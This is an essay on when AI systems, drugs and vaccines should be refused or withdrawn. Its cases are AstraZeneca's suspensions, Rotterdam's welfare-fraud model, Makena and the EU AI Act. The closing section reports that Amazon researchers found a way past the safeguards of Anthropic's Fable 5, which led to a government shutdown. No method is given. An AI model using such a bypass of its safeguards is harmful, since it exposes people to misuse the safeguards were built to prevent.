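Countries drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Germany restarted on 31 March for people over 60 and priority groups, then dropped the age limit in early May to speed up vaccination. Spain, Italy and Belgium also reserved the vaccine for older people. The UK never suspended it, but from 7 April offered people under 30 an alternative, and later raised that age to 40. Denmark stopped using it on 14 April.

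Pugh and colleagues distinguish between uncertain and known risks. In mid-March the risk was uncertain, because the vaccine seemed to be linked to some clots but nobody yet understood the link. Governments had to decide whether to keep giving the vaccine while researchers investigated. By 7 April the risk was known, at least roughly, and governments had to choose between a warning, a restriction and a complete withdrawal. A suspension suits an uncertain risk because it gives researchers time without exposing more people, although some suspensions are hard to undo. There is much less reason to prolong a suspension once the risk is known. The risk from the triage tool in the first hospital is still uncertain.

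Supporters of the suspensions also hoped that putting safety first would protect public trust in vaccines. But the suspensions could just as easily have reduced trust by suggesting that the vaccine was dangerous. The press reported that some British patients cancelled their appointments after other European countries suspended the vaccine. Pugh and colleagues rightly treat the effect on trust as an empirical question, and warn against assuming that the most cautious policy is best for public trust.

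### What a suspension costs

A suspension does more harm in some places than in others. Pugh and colleagues identify four factors that determine how much:

- The number of people who will get a vaccine later, or never, because of the suspension. This depends partly on whether the country has enough of another vaccine.
- How likely those people are to die if they catch the disease. For unvaccinated people with COVID-19, the average risk was about 0.3% at ages 55 to 59 and 8.3% over 80.
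- How common the disease is at the time. In March 2021 the figure ranged from 15 to 1,521 cases per 100,000 people across Europe, a hundredfold difference.
- The number of people who have had one dose and are waiting for another. France recommended a different vaccine for their second dose, although there was not yet any direct evidence about mixing the two.

These factors may explain some of the disagreement between countries. A government that had already vaccinated its oldest citizens, had few infections and had other vaccines in stock could suspend AstraZeneca's without doing much harm. The same decision in a country without those advantages could have led to many deaths.

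The last factor is the only one that concerns people who had already started. For everyone else, suspending a vaccine means withholding it, even though the programme has begun. By contrast, nearly all users of an AI system in daily use are like people between doses, because they have arranged their work or their lives around something they expect to use again tomorrow. A suspended AI system also stops affecting people at once, whereas a vaccine can't be removed from someone who has already had it.

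Because precaution can itself cause harm, governments should reject what Pugh and colleagues call simple precaution, the principle that avoiding harm from a vaccine takes absolute priority over any benefit from its continued use. Under this principle, a government would have to withdraw a vaccine that killed one person and saved a million. A more reasonable way to be cautious is to require that the benefits exceed the risks by a wide margin, but the government then has to estimate both.

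### Calculating the benefit to each group

In 2021, many people compared the risk of the vaccine with the risk of the disease. Pugh and colleagues describe a BBC graphic that put a 25-year-old's risk of serious harm from the vaccine at about 11 in a million and their risk of dying with coronavirus at about 23 in a million. This comparison leaves out how well the vaccine works, so it would seem to favour vaccination even if the vaccine were useless.

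Pugh and colleagues therefore propose a direct benefit formula, which subtracts the harm that a person can expect from a vaccine from the benefit that the same person can expect:

direct benefit = expected benefit − expected harm

In their deliberately extreme example, a person has a 40% risk of dying from a disease, and the vaccine carries a 30% risk of a fatal side effect. The vaccine removes only part of the 40% risk, so simply comparing 40 with 30 overstates its benefit. If *e* is its effectiveness, the direct benefit is 0.40 × *e* − 0.30. A vaccine that is 60% effective removes 24 percentage points of risk and adds 30, leaving the person 6 points worse off. One that is 90% effective removes 36, leaving the person 6 points better off. The vaccine is worth taking only if it is more than 75% effective (0.30 ÷ 0.40).

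The Winton group, whose published charts Pugh and colleagues discuss, made a similar comparison with real data on AstraZeneca's vaccine. It estimated how many clots the vaccine would cause and how many intensive-care admissions for COVID-19 it would prevent over 16 weeks, assuming the vaccine was 80% effective at every age. The table's figures are per 100,000 people, and the last column is admissions prevented minus clots.

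| Age | Exposure to the virus | Admissions prevented | Clots caused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | Low | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 20–29 | High | 6.9 | 1.1 | +5.8 |
| 60–69 | Low | 14.1 | 0.2 | +13.9 |
| 60–69 | High | 127.7 | 0.2 | +127.5 |

The subtraction is crude because it treats a clot and an intensive-care admission as equally bad. For people in their twenties, the loss at low exposure is only about three people in a million, and it becomes a gain if infections rise. For people in their sixties, the benefit is large at either level of exposure.

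When infections were low, giving AstraZeneca's vaccine to everyone would probably have done slightly more harm than good to people in their twenties, while stopping it for everyone would have left people in their sixties exposed to a much larger danger from COVID-19. An age limit avoided both problems, especially where younger people could soon get another vaccine. When a vaccine's risks outweigh its benefits only for some groups, it should be withdrawn only for those groups. The same reasoning supports ending the use of RotaShield in the United States while testing it in countries with far more rotavirus deaths.

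But a restriction can also do harm. In 2009, the World Health Organization advised against starting infants on a rotavirus vaccine at 15 weeks or older, because the bowel obstruction is naturally more common after three months. In poor countries, many babies arrive late for their vaccinations, so this rule excluded them altogether. Patel and colleagues estimated that dropping the age limits would prevent about 47,200 more rotavirus deaths a year and cause about 294 more deaths from the obstruction. A restriction, like a full withdrawal, therefore requires evidence about the people who would lose access.

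The equivalent of an age limit for the triage tool would be to stop using it to rank patients over 70. This may well be better than removing the tool, but the comparison with vaccines is not exact. Vaccinating a 65-year-old does not give a 25-year-old a clot. Patients in a waiting room share one queue, so moving one patient up moves someone else down. Nurses would still have to decide where to place the older patients among those the tool ranks.

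### When others benefit

The direct benefit formula counts only what happens to the person who receives the vaccine. A vaccine may also stop that person from infecting others. Vaccinating people in their twenties might protect their grandparents, even if the vaccine does the young people themselves slightly more harm than good.

Pugh and colleagues set out three policies. Under one, a government would allow a vaccine for a group only if its direct benefit to that group passes some threshold, which might be zero or higher, but this would stop people from choosing to take a small risk for the sake of others. Under another, the threshold would apply to the total benefit, which also counts the protection of everyone else. This would allow a vaccine that does its recipients more harm than good if other people gain enough. The policy appeals to utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, but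 critics object that the government could be using some people merely as a means of helping others.

The remaining policy combines the two. The government allows a vaccine for any group that clearly benefits from it directly. For other groups, it allows the vaccine only when the total benefit is large enough and the direct benefit doesn't fall below a fixed minimum, which rules out a vaccine that is too dangerous for the person receiving it, however many other people it might save. Pugh and colleagues expect this policy to attract the widest support, because people with different moral views can accept it and set the thresholds differently. The hardest threshold to choose is the minimum direct benefit. A minimum of zero means that nobody receives a vaccine that is bad for them on average, while a minimum just below zero would let young adults take a small risk to protect older people. On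 the EMA's view of the evidence, none of the policies supported a complete suspension in mid-2021 if other vaccines were still scarce.

### A right to take risks

Another argument against the suspensions is that they infringed people's right to decide which risks to take with their own health. This argument does not depend on adding up benefits. During the pandemic, everyone had to risk either a clot from the vaccine or COVID-19 without it. Most governments let people refuse the vaccine and accept the risk of the disease, but the suspensions prevented people from choosing the vaccine's risk, which was usually smaller. Many governments also let adults smoke, which is far more dangerous and doesn't protect anyone. On this view, governments should explain what they know and don't know about a vaccine, and let people decide whether to take it.

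One objection to a right to choose a suspended vaccine is that governments have a duty to protect people and may limit their choices to do so, as they do with seat belt laws. Defenders of the right reply that a suspension doesn't protect people if it leaves them exposed to a greater danger. This reply holds for a 65-year-old, but not for a 25-year-old when there are few infections, because the suspension may then make the 25-year-old slightly safer. Defenders must then appeal to the right alone, or to the young person's wish to protect others.

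Critics can also say that people could wait for another vaccine, though one that arrives in three months is little help to someone who may catch the disease next week. If critics appeal instead to the difference between causing and allowing harm, defenders answer that a government that takes away an available vaccine has acted, and so has not merely allowed the resulting infections.

A more serious difficulty is that a right to take a risk may not include a right to have someone else provide the means. Governments allow people to buy cigarettes but don't hand them out at public clinics. A health service that stops offering a vaccine may be wrong to do so, but that is different from forbidding it. Pugh and colleagues also question whether people can make a well-informed choice while the evidence is changing every week, and whether doctors should ever expose a willing patient to a net harm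 for the benefit of others. These objections limit the right, but an adult's informed wish to keep using a vaccine still has some weight.

The right to take risks does not apply to people who did not choose the risk. Even RotaShield is an awkward case, because parents decided for infants who could not choose. Parents may take reasonable risks on a child's behalf, but that authority is narrower than an adult's freedom to take risks for themselves. With AI, the people at risk are often strangers to whoever chose the system. An adult who wants to keep using a chatbot for advice about their own diet can appeal to the right to take risks, but a hospital cannot use it to defend a triage tool, because the risk falls on the patients. The hospital has to show that the tool is good for those patients, or at least that it treats them fairly. A city that uses AI to decide whom to investigate has an even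 harder case to make, since many of the people it selects would strongly prefer not to be investigated.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, its code and its training data. The data came from people the city had already investigated, labelled by whether they had broken the rules, deliberately or not. The model contained 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, with each new tree built to correct earlier trees' mistakes. It used 315 pieces of information to produce a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score and selected about 1,000 a year from the top for investigation.

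Some people had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits.

The city had a reasonable case for the model. It believed it could not check every recipient within a year or two, according to a minister's answers to a Dutch MP's written questions (Leijten and Bruins Slot, 2022). The model directed checks towards the people most likely to be receiving the wrong amount and spared others the paperwork. An employee always carried out the investigation and decided whether the benefit was correct. The city also told Lighthouse Reports that finding errors early was better for recipients, because the outcome gets more unpleasant the longer an error lasts.

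In April 2021, the city's auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that the model could produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy, which can stand in for a migrant background. People the city called in could not find out what part the algorithm had played. Within days, a trade union and a civil-rights group, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), asked the city council to stop profiling people in this way until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. They wanted a suspension because of an uncertain risk, similar to those some governments had imposed on the vaccine a month earlier.

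Later investigations supported the auditor's warning. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, identical except that everyone had poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and ran both through the model. It flagged more than twice as many people in the poor-Dutch copy. A migrant mother was over five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. According to the official description, *Re-examining benefit recipients* in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model did not process age or health status. This appears to be wrong. Lighthouse Reports, which had the model file, found that age influenced the score more than anything else, and that younger people got higher scores. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, so the model was trained on very little data about that age group.

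These results do not show how many people the model wrongly flagged in each group. The city would not release the outcomes of past investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the groups with higher scores had more errors in their benefits. Even if they did, that might partly have been because the city had investigated them more often.

Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021, though accounts of the date vary. The Algorithm Register gives February 2022, and *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) says the city discontinued the model in 2023 after the Lighthouse investigation. But a letter from the city's executive to the council (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023) confirms that the city last used it in 2021, so the journalists' findings cannot have been the reason. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could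 not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. It worked on a replacement but eventually gave that up too, because it concluded that it could not rule out discrimination.

### Whether Rotterdam was right to stop

The harm from the suspension can be roughly estimated. When Rotterdam chose people at random, it found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. Its internal evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If this means that the model found half as many cases again, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule, and the other 68 were investigated for nothing. Replacing 1,000 of the model's selections with random ones would then have left roughly 100 more breaches undiscovered each year, many of them perhaps honest mistakes. This loss is real but very small compared with the harm of stopping a vaccine in a pandemic. The city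 also had immediate replacements for the model, because it was already using random samples and themed investigations.

The direct benefit formula is less helpful here. A person who has done nothing wrong and is selected anyway gets almost nothing from the model, so it would fail a threshold of zero for that person. But a random check or any tax audit would fail too. A city that gives out public money has to check some people who would rather not be checked, and it can justify this by the benefit to everyone else. It also has to justify how it shares out the burden. A random sample gives everyone the same chance of being investigated, whereas the model concentrated investigations on young people, parents and people with poor Dutch. The modest gain in breaches found does not seem enough to excuse that.

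Withdrawing only the worst variables might have worked in principle, but an independent commission judged Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people it affected. In its report, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the commission accepted that a city could use risk profiling under strict conditions. It would allow some of the variables Rotterdam had used, such as missed appointments and age, but not gender, postcode, low literacy, the number of children or visits to a psychologist. It also wanted cities to combine profiling with random samples, so that a model would not learn only from its own past selections. Since Rotterdam had also tried four times already to fix the selection, ending the model's use was reasonable.

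### What AI systems lack

The case against suspending AstraZeneca's vaccine was strong mainly because large trials had already shown that it worked. Only the rare side effect was in doubt. In Rotterdam, both the harm and the benefit were uncertain. An organisation that wants to keep an AI system can always warn that precaution does harm, but the warning is unconvincing if nobody has measured the system's benefits.

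Vaccine regulators also had a baseline. The German authorities could tell that seven clots were too many because they knew roughly how many to expect among 1.6 million unvaccinated people. Nobody had comparable figures for how often Rotterdam's older methods had picked out migrants or young mothers who had done nothing wrong. Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than traditional methods. The city's internal comparison with random selection did not cover those methods or the burden on different groups. The city could have compared the results group by group, because it was running its random samples alongside the model.

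Evidence about a vaccine also stays relevant for longer than evidence about an AI model. Every dose is supposed to be the same, so a clot in Germany is relevant to a decision in Spain. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and about 30% of the variables changed between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. People affected by a model are also harder to hear from, because someone selected for investigation may not know that the model exists. A person who develops a clot after a vaccination knows about the vaccination and can tell a doctor.

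Sometimes a tool can be judged without a baseline. If it can score the same person differently on the same facts, it is defective however well the older methods worked. Nissewaard, a municipality near Rotterdam, stopped using a similar tool after the research organisation TNO found that it gave different results for the same input, according to the Dutch government's answers in Tweede Kamer (2021). TNO also found it hard to check whether the tool's supplier met the relevant requirements.

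The nurses' worry about the triage tool is different. Some delay for older patients with vague complaints is probably inevitable, because their illnesses are hard to recognise, and nurses ranking patients without the tool will have missed some of them too. The hospital still has its records from before it bought the tool, so it can compare how long such patients waited then, and what happened to them, with the past year.

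## What must be shown to refuse an AI system and to withdraw one

The first hospital's records might show whether its triage tool ranks older patients too low, but somebody has to check them. Until then, the managers can keep the tool on because nobody has shown that it is harmful, or switch it off because nobody has shown that it is safe. The right default depends on who bears the burden of proof. Whoever bears it has to produce the evidence, and loses if there isn't enough. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be.

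A vendor that wants to sell the tool to the second hospital bears the burden of proof. The managers there can refuse it because the evidence is thin, without showing that anything is wrong with it. At the first hospital, the burden has probably passed to the nurses, although nobody decided that it should. The tool will keep running unless they can make a case against it. The standard of proof may have risen too. A rumour of odd rankings might put off a buyer, but managers who have organised a department around the tool may want a full audit before they act.

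The burden of proof and the standard of proof can change independently. A law could require a regulator to make the case against a product already on sale, but let it act on reasonable suspicion. Or it could keep the burden on the maker permanently, but accept weaker evidence from the maker once the product has been in use for years without trouble. People who think withdrawal should be harder than refusal may have either change in mind.

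### How strong the evidence should be

A sensible standard depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The hospital could keep a harmful tool or give up a good one. Let *p* be the probability that the tool does more harm than good, *H* the net harm of a year's use if it does, and *B* the net benefit of a year's use if it doesn't. The hospital is better off without the tool when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as:

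*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is 30 and *B* is 10, in whatever units the hospital uses to compare outcomes. The threshold is then 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%. If the chance that the tool is harmful is 30%, the hospital should do without it, even though it is probably a good tool. The formula gives the same threshold for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, as the equivalence thesis would suggest.

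Suppose removing the tool would also disrupt the department, a loss of 4 whether or not the tool is harmful. The threshold for removal rises to (10 + 4) ÷ 40, or 35%. This is higher than the threshold for refusal but still far from certainty. In practice, managers can't put exact numbers on any of this. When the evidence is too poor even for a rough estimate of *p*, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

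### American drug law

Drug regulation in the United States has the clearest rules on both questions. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 355. New drugs*, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application, which must include full reports of studies on whether the drug is safe and effective. If those studies are missing or weak, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse the drug without proving that it is unsafe or ineffective.

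The eCFR's *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* requires the FDA to start the process of withdrawing a drug's approval by notifying the company and offering it a hearing on the proposal. The grounds for withdrawal include false statements in the application and evidence that the drug is unsafe. They are in the main drug statute, the U.S. Congress's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), which Congress has amended many times.

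The FDA can also withdraw a drug for lack of effectiveness without proving that it is useless. It only has to find that new information, taken together with the old, leaves too little good evidence that the drug works. This is close to the standard the company had to meet for approval. Approval and withdrawal differ more in the effect of delay, which keeps a drug from patients before approval and keeps it on sale afterwards.

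There is an exception for emergencies. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary may suspend a drug's approval immediately, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards. Congress did not allow the secretary to delegate this power, so the officials who review drugs every day cannot use it. The power suits cases where a drug is suddenly killing people, but is of little use when a drug is merely ineffective.

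### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection meant to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a small study, according to Fortune (2023). The agency used accelerated approval, which lets it approve drugs for serious conditions before their safety and effectiveness are fully proven. Later studies are supposed to provide that proof. The confirmatory trial's results, released in 2019, did not show that Makena worked.

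*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the final decision came two and a half years after the FDA first proposed withdrawal. At a public hearing in October 2022, the FDA's drug centre, the manufacturer Covis and members of the public gave presentations, and an advisory committee voted. Covis and the drug centre then had until 6 March 2023 to submit further arguments. According to the official notice (FDA, 2023), approval of Makena and of eight applications for generic versions ended on 6 April 2023.

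So doctors could prescribe Makena for more than three years after its confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit. The drug can cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, and FDA staff had concluded that there was no benefit to keeping it available. A company applying in 2020 to sell an identical drug, with the same two studies, would have had little chance of approval, so by the equivalence test Makena should have been withdrawn much sooner.

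The hearing had a purpose, since the early study had pointed to a real benefit and Covis was entitled to argue that the later trial was misleading. But this doesn't explain why the process took two and a half years, or why Makena had to stay on sale throughout. According to Fortune, it was the first time the FDA had formally forced out a drug approved on promising early data, because other companies had given in once the agency made its intentions clear. Most such withdrawals were presumably faster. Still, a company that fights a withdrawal can gain years of extra sales, even if it loses.

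### The EU AI Act, step by step

The AI Act requires a provider to carry out a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers do this themselves, with no outside assessor, for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. A provider of a biometric system, such as one for recognising faces, needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Under the July 2026 amendments, published by the European Union, a provider of a listed system that is also a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure for that product. The triage tool could therefore need an outside assessor.

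The provider therefore bears the burden of proof before sale, but it often also decides whether it has met that burden. If it later makes a substantial modification, it must assess the system again, even if only existing customers will use the new version. This resembles a legal version of the equivalence test, because a heavily altered system must qualify as a new one would.

Under Article 20, in the European Commission's text of the Act, a provider must take action as soon as it has "reason to consider" that a high-risk system it has sold breaches the Act, even if no harm has occurred. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The standard is low, but the provider has to apply it and stands to lose money.

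Under Article 79, a national authority must examine a system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, the company has at most 15 working days to carry out the authority's order, according to the European Commission's text. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority imposes provisional measures and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measures count as justified unless the Commission or a member state objects within three months, or within 30 days if the Act prohibits that kind of system.

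The authority has the burden of proof here, but it has to show only a breach of the rules, not an injury. For high-risk systems, the provider must keep documentation showing that the system complies. A provider with no evidence of compliance could lose for that reason alone, so it carries part of the burden for as long as the system is on sale. On paper, the whole procedure takes weeks or months, compared with years for Makena.

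The European Commission's *Article 82* page covers high-risk AI systems that follow every rule but are still dangerous. The national authority must require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, even if the system passed its assessment. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

General-purpose models do not go through a conformity assessment. Article 93, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also ask for milder steps to reduce a danger, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. The article attaches no such condition to withdrawal. Read literally, it requires less evidence for a request to remove a model than for a request to improve its safeguards. Lawmakers probably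 didn't intend this, and a court might well decide that a withdrawal is "appropriate" only when the evidence is strong. The AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can close the matter by making the provider's promises binding.

The AI Office has to follow a fuller procedure for systems that a company builds on its own model. Before deciding that such a system breaks the Act, the office must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to see the file. If the company disobeys, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

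Only part of this applies yet. The table gives the dates, which follow from the amendments and from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page.

| Provision | Who has to show or do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements behind the conformity assessment | Provider shows that a high-risk system meets them | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
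| Article 20 | Provider acts on its own doubts about a high-risk system | Same dates |
| Article 79 | National authority shows that a risky system breaks the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 82 | National authority shows that a compliant high-risk system is still a risk | 2 August 2026, but of little use before the requirements apply |
| Article 93 | Commission considers a measure against a general-purpose model necessary and appropriate | 2 August 2026 |

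In December 2026, a national authority can therefore order withdrawals but has few rules to enforce. It can act on breaches of the transparency rules and against prohibited systems, which since 2 December have included the sexual-image tools the July amendments banned. If it suspected that a triage tool was putting older patients at risk, it could open an evaluation, but the requirements the tool might fail will not apply for another year. EU lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and national bodies were not ready, and starting on time would have raised companies' costs. Even once they apply, most systems already on sale will be exempt.

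### Recalls of AI medical devices

Many AI-enabled medical devices reach American hospitals with less evidence than Makena had in 2011. Nearly all go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker doesn't have to test the device prospectively on people.

For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. They sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a device could be counted more than once.

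Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Most of the events, 109, involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. More than half were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 had been open for over three years. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

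An American recall can be a correction made while the device stays in use, so these figures are not a count of withdrawals. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a later cohort study, found that few such devices had been formally withdrawn. Lee and colleagues also do not show that missing validation causes recalls, since companies that skip it may be careless in other ways. The odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for companies listed on the stock market as for others. This may be because investors push for fast launches, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or because these companies sell many more units and faults come to light sooner. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, and companies may fix many faults in AI through such updates.

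Even so, we would expect early recalls if some faults that a trial could have caught were reaching patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* has a similar result for a slightly different set of devices, a median of 1.2 years between authorisation and recall. A regulator that accepts limited evidence at the start is relying on later use to reveal problems, which works only if it can act quickly on what it learns. Lee and colleagues suggest asking for prospective tests, or letting a clearance lapse if the maker doesn't supply confirming data.

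### Whether withdrawal should need stronger proof

Removing a system causes losses that refusing it would not have caused, such as disrupted work, and these can justify asking for better evidence. But the hospital already accounted for disruption by raising its threshold from 25% to 35%. A general rule that withdrawals need stronger proof would count the same loss twice and protect even systems whose removal would disrupt nobody.

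A different argument is that companies need to know which rules they will have to follow. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this in the July amendments. To avoid disrupting the market, they gave providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video four extra months to mark the output of products already on sale. Legal certainty is a good reason to publish criteria, give notice and hold a hearing, and a reason not to punish a company for breaking a rule that did not exist when it acted. It is a much weaker reason to leave a harmful system in use. Under Article 82, a company can know the rules and also know that new evidence may count against its product.

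Few companies would spend years on a medical AI tool that a regulator could remove because of a rumour, and few hospitals would retrain their staff to use it. This rules out a very low standard for withdrawal, but it doesn't favour a very high one. A company that expects its product to stay on sale whatever happens has little reason to pay for a trial that might go badly, and it takes customers from rivals that may have paid for such trials. Strong protection for existing products therefore encourages companies to invest in getting products to market first, whether or not those products work.

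Another argument for restraining regulators in particular is that they get blamed for visible injuries but rarely for the harms of precaution, so they may be too quick to act. But hospital managers and companies have reasons to withdraw a system too slowly, since they would have to admit a mistake or lose revenue. A higher standard for withdrawal might correct the regulators' bias, but it would make the managers' and companies' bias worse.

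The main argument against a higher bar for withdrawal is that if systems can be deployed on little evidence, more bad ones will get in, and the higher bar will keep more of them in use. A strict standard for withdrawal is reasonable for something like AstraZeneca's vaccine, because a few alarming reports had to outweigh the results of large trials. If nobody tested a product before its release, such reports have very little evidence to outweigh.

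The people who see the harm tend to lack the data to prove it, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. Nurses who collect suspicious cases can't inspect the vendor's test results. If critics had to meet the full burden of proof, a provider could keep its system in use by withholding its records.

Dividing the burden would be fairer. Critics would have to give a credible reason for concern, and the provider or deployer, who holds the records, would then have to show that the system was good enough to keep. The nurses' handful of cases, though too few to condemn the triage tool, would oblige the hospital to go through its records by a fixed date, and to suspend the tool if it missed that date or if the records did not support keeping it. Such a rule exposes providers to frivolous complaints, so critics would have to base their concern on something specific, such as named cases or a test that others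 can repeat.

### Systems that nobody approved

Makena's withdrawal reversed the FDA's 2011 approval. Many AI systems have no such approval to reverse. Most face no specific requirements under the AI Act, according to one of the Act's recitals, or explanatory passages, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Rotterdam had been using its model for four years when the city's auditor published its warning. In such cases, people outside the organisation first examine the system in public during the debate over withdrawal.

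Official clearance can also involve less scrutiny than people assume. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that a device needs only to resemble an earlier one to get 510(k) clearance. The earlier device may itself have had no rigorous testing, so gaps in the evidence can carry over from one device to the next. The FDA decided to clear each of these devices, but often without determining whether it made patients better off.

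This weakens some of the arguments for caution about withdrawal. McGee and Carter objected that withdrawal reopens an earlier, usually fair decision, but their objection doesn't apply if nobody made such a decision on the public's behalf. The hospital's managers did choose to buy the triage tool, but they were deciding what suited their department, quite possibly on the vendor's evidence. Similarly, anyone applying the "if I'd only known" test has to imagine what a careful reviewer would have decided, because there was no such reviewer.

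The equivalence thesis still holds, because it concerns what would be permissible, not what anyone decided. A regulator that first examines a system after a million people have started using it can still consider whether it would be right to allow an identical system into use today. It should, however, conduct a fuller review than usual. The FDA had studies of Makena's benefits on file, but an authority looking at an unreviewed system may have complaints about harm and no evidence of benefits, even if the system has them.

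Lawmakers may decline to check every product in advance because checking would cost too much, which does not show that each one is safe. This weakens an objection a provider might make, that it built a business relying on lawmakers' choice to leave its kind of product unreviewed. That choice is also easier to defend if someone can step in later. The AI Act is not entirely clear on whether authorities can do so for every system. The recital about the majority of systems says that authorities may act on any AI system that presents a risk in accordance with the Act. Another recital, also reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the Article 79 procedure as being for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those that break the transparency rules. A chatbot that gave dangerous diet advice but was honest about being a chatbot might fall outside all of these categories, and authorities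 would then have to rely on other laws, such as product safety law.

### What to compare the system with

The case for refusing or withdrawing an AI system can change with the alternative it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 1,000 older patients who urgently need a doctor, the triage tool ranks 30 too low. If the hospital had no triage and saw people in order of arrival, 150 would wait too long. Nurses working alone used to rank 40 too low, and a rival tool would rank 20 too low. The tool is much better than no triage and slightly better than the nurses, but worse than its rival.

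The hospital should compare the tool with whatever would really replace it. No emergency department would go back to seeing patients in order of arrival, so doing better than that is no reason to keep the tool. If the rival tool will take six months to install, the realistic alternative until then is triage by the nurses, and the hospital should keep its current tool until the rival is ready. A hospital that has neither tool can make the same comparison and wait for the better one.

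A regulator is in a different position, because it decides for every hospital at once. It should not force a tool out of use merely because a better one exists, since some hospitals may be unable to afford the better one or connect it to their records. Alternatives still matter to the regulator because they reduce the harm a withdrawal would do. Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act do not mention what would replace a risky system, but an authority can and should consider this when it chooses an "appropriate" measure. Otherwise, it could remove a tool that misses 30 patients and leave hospitals with a method that misses 40.

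Women who took Makena had no approved alternative, as Covis stressed when it withdrew the drug, in BioPharma Boardroom's *Covis Statement on FDA Decision to Withdraw Approval of Makena®* (2023). The lack of an alternative would have been a powerful reason to keep a drug that worked. But it can't make up for a lack of evidence that the drug works, because the choice is then between an injection with side effects and no injection. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, withdrew Makena's approval although he called the lack of an effective treatment tragic.

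Comparing a system only with its rivals has the same weakness as 510(k) clearance, because the products on the market may all perform about equally well without being much use. The comparison can also mislead a hospital that wants to switch. If the rival triage tool runs on the same general-purpose model as the old one, it may rank the same older patients too low, in which case switching would not help them.

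## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government took about nine hours to get Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models, switched off. By comparison, the FDA took two and a half years to remove Makena. The American company Anthropic had launched both models three days before the shutdown. The government used an export-control letter to a single company, a tool it had never used on a model that people reach over the internet.

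### Launch, shutdown and return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is very good at finding software flaws that defenders can repair or attackers can use to break in. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

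Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that the next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models down. Demir (2026), citing Axios, puts this demand at 1 pm Eastern time. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 pm.

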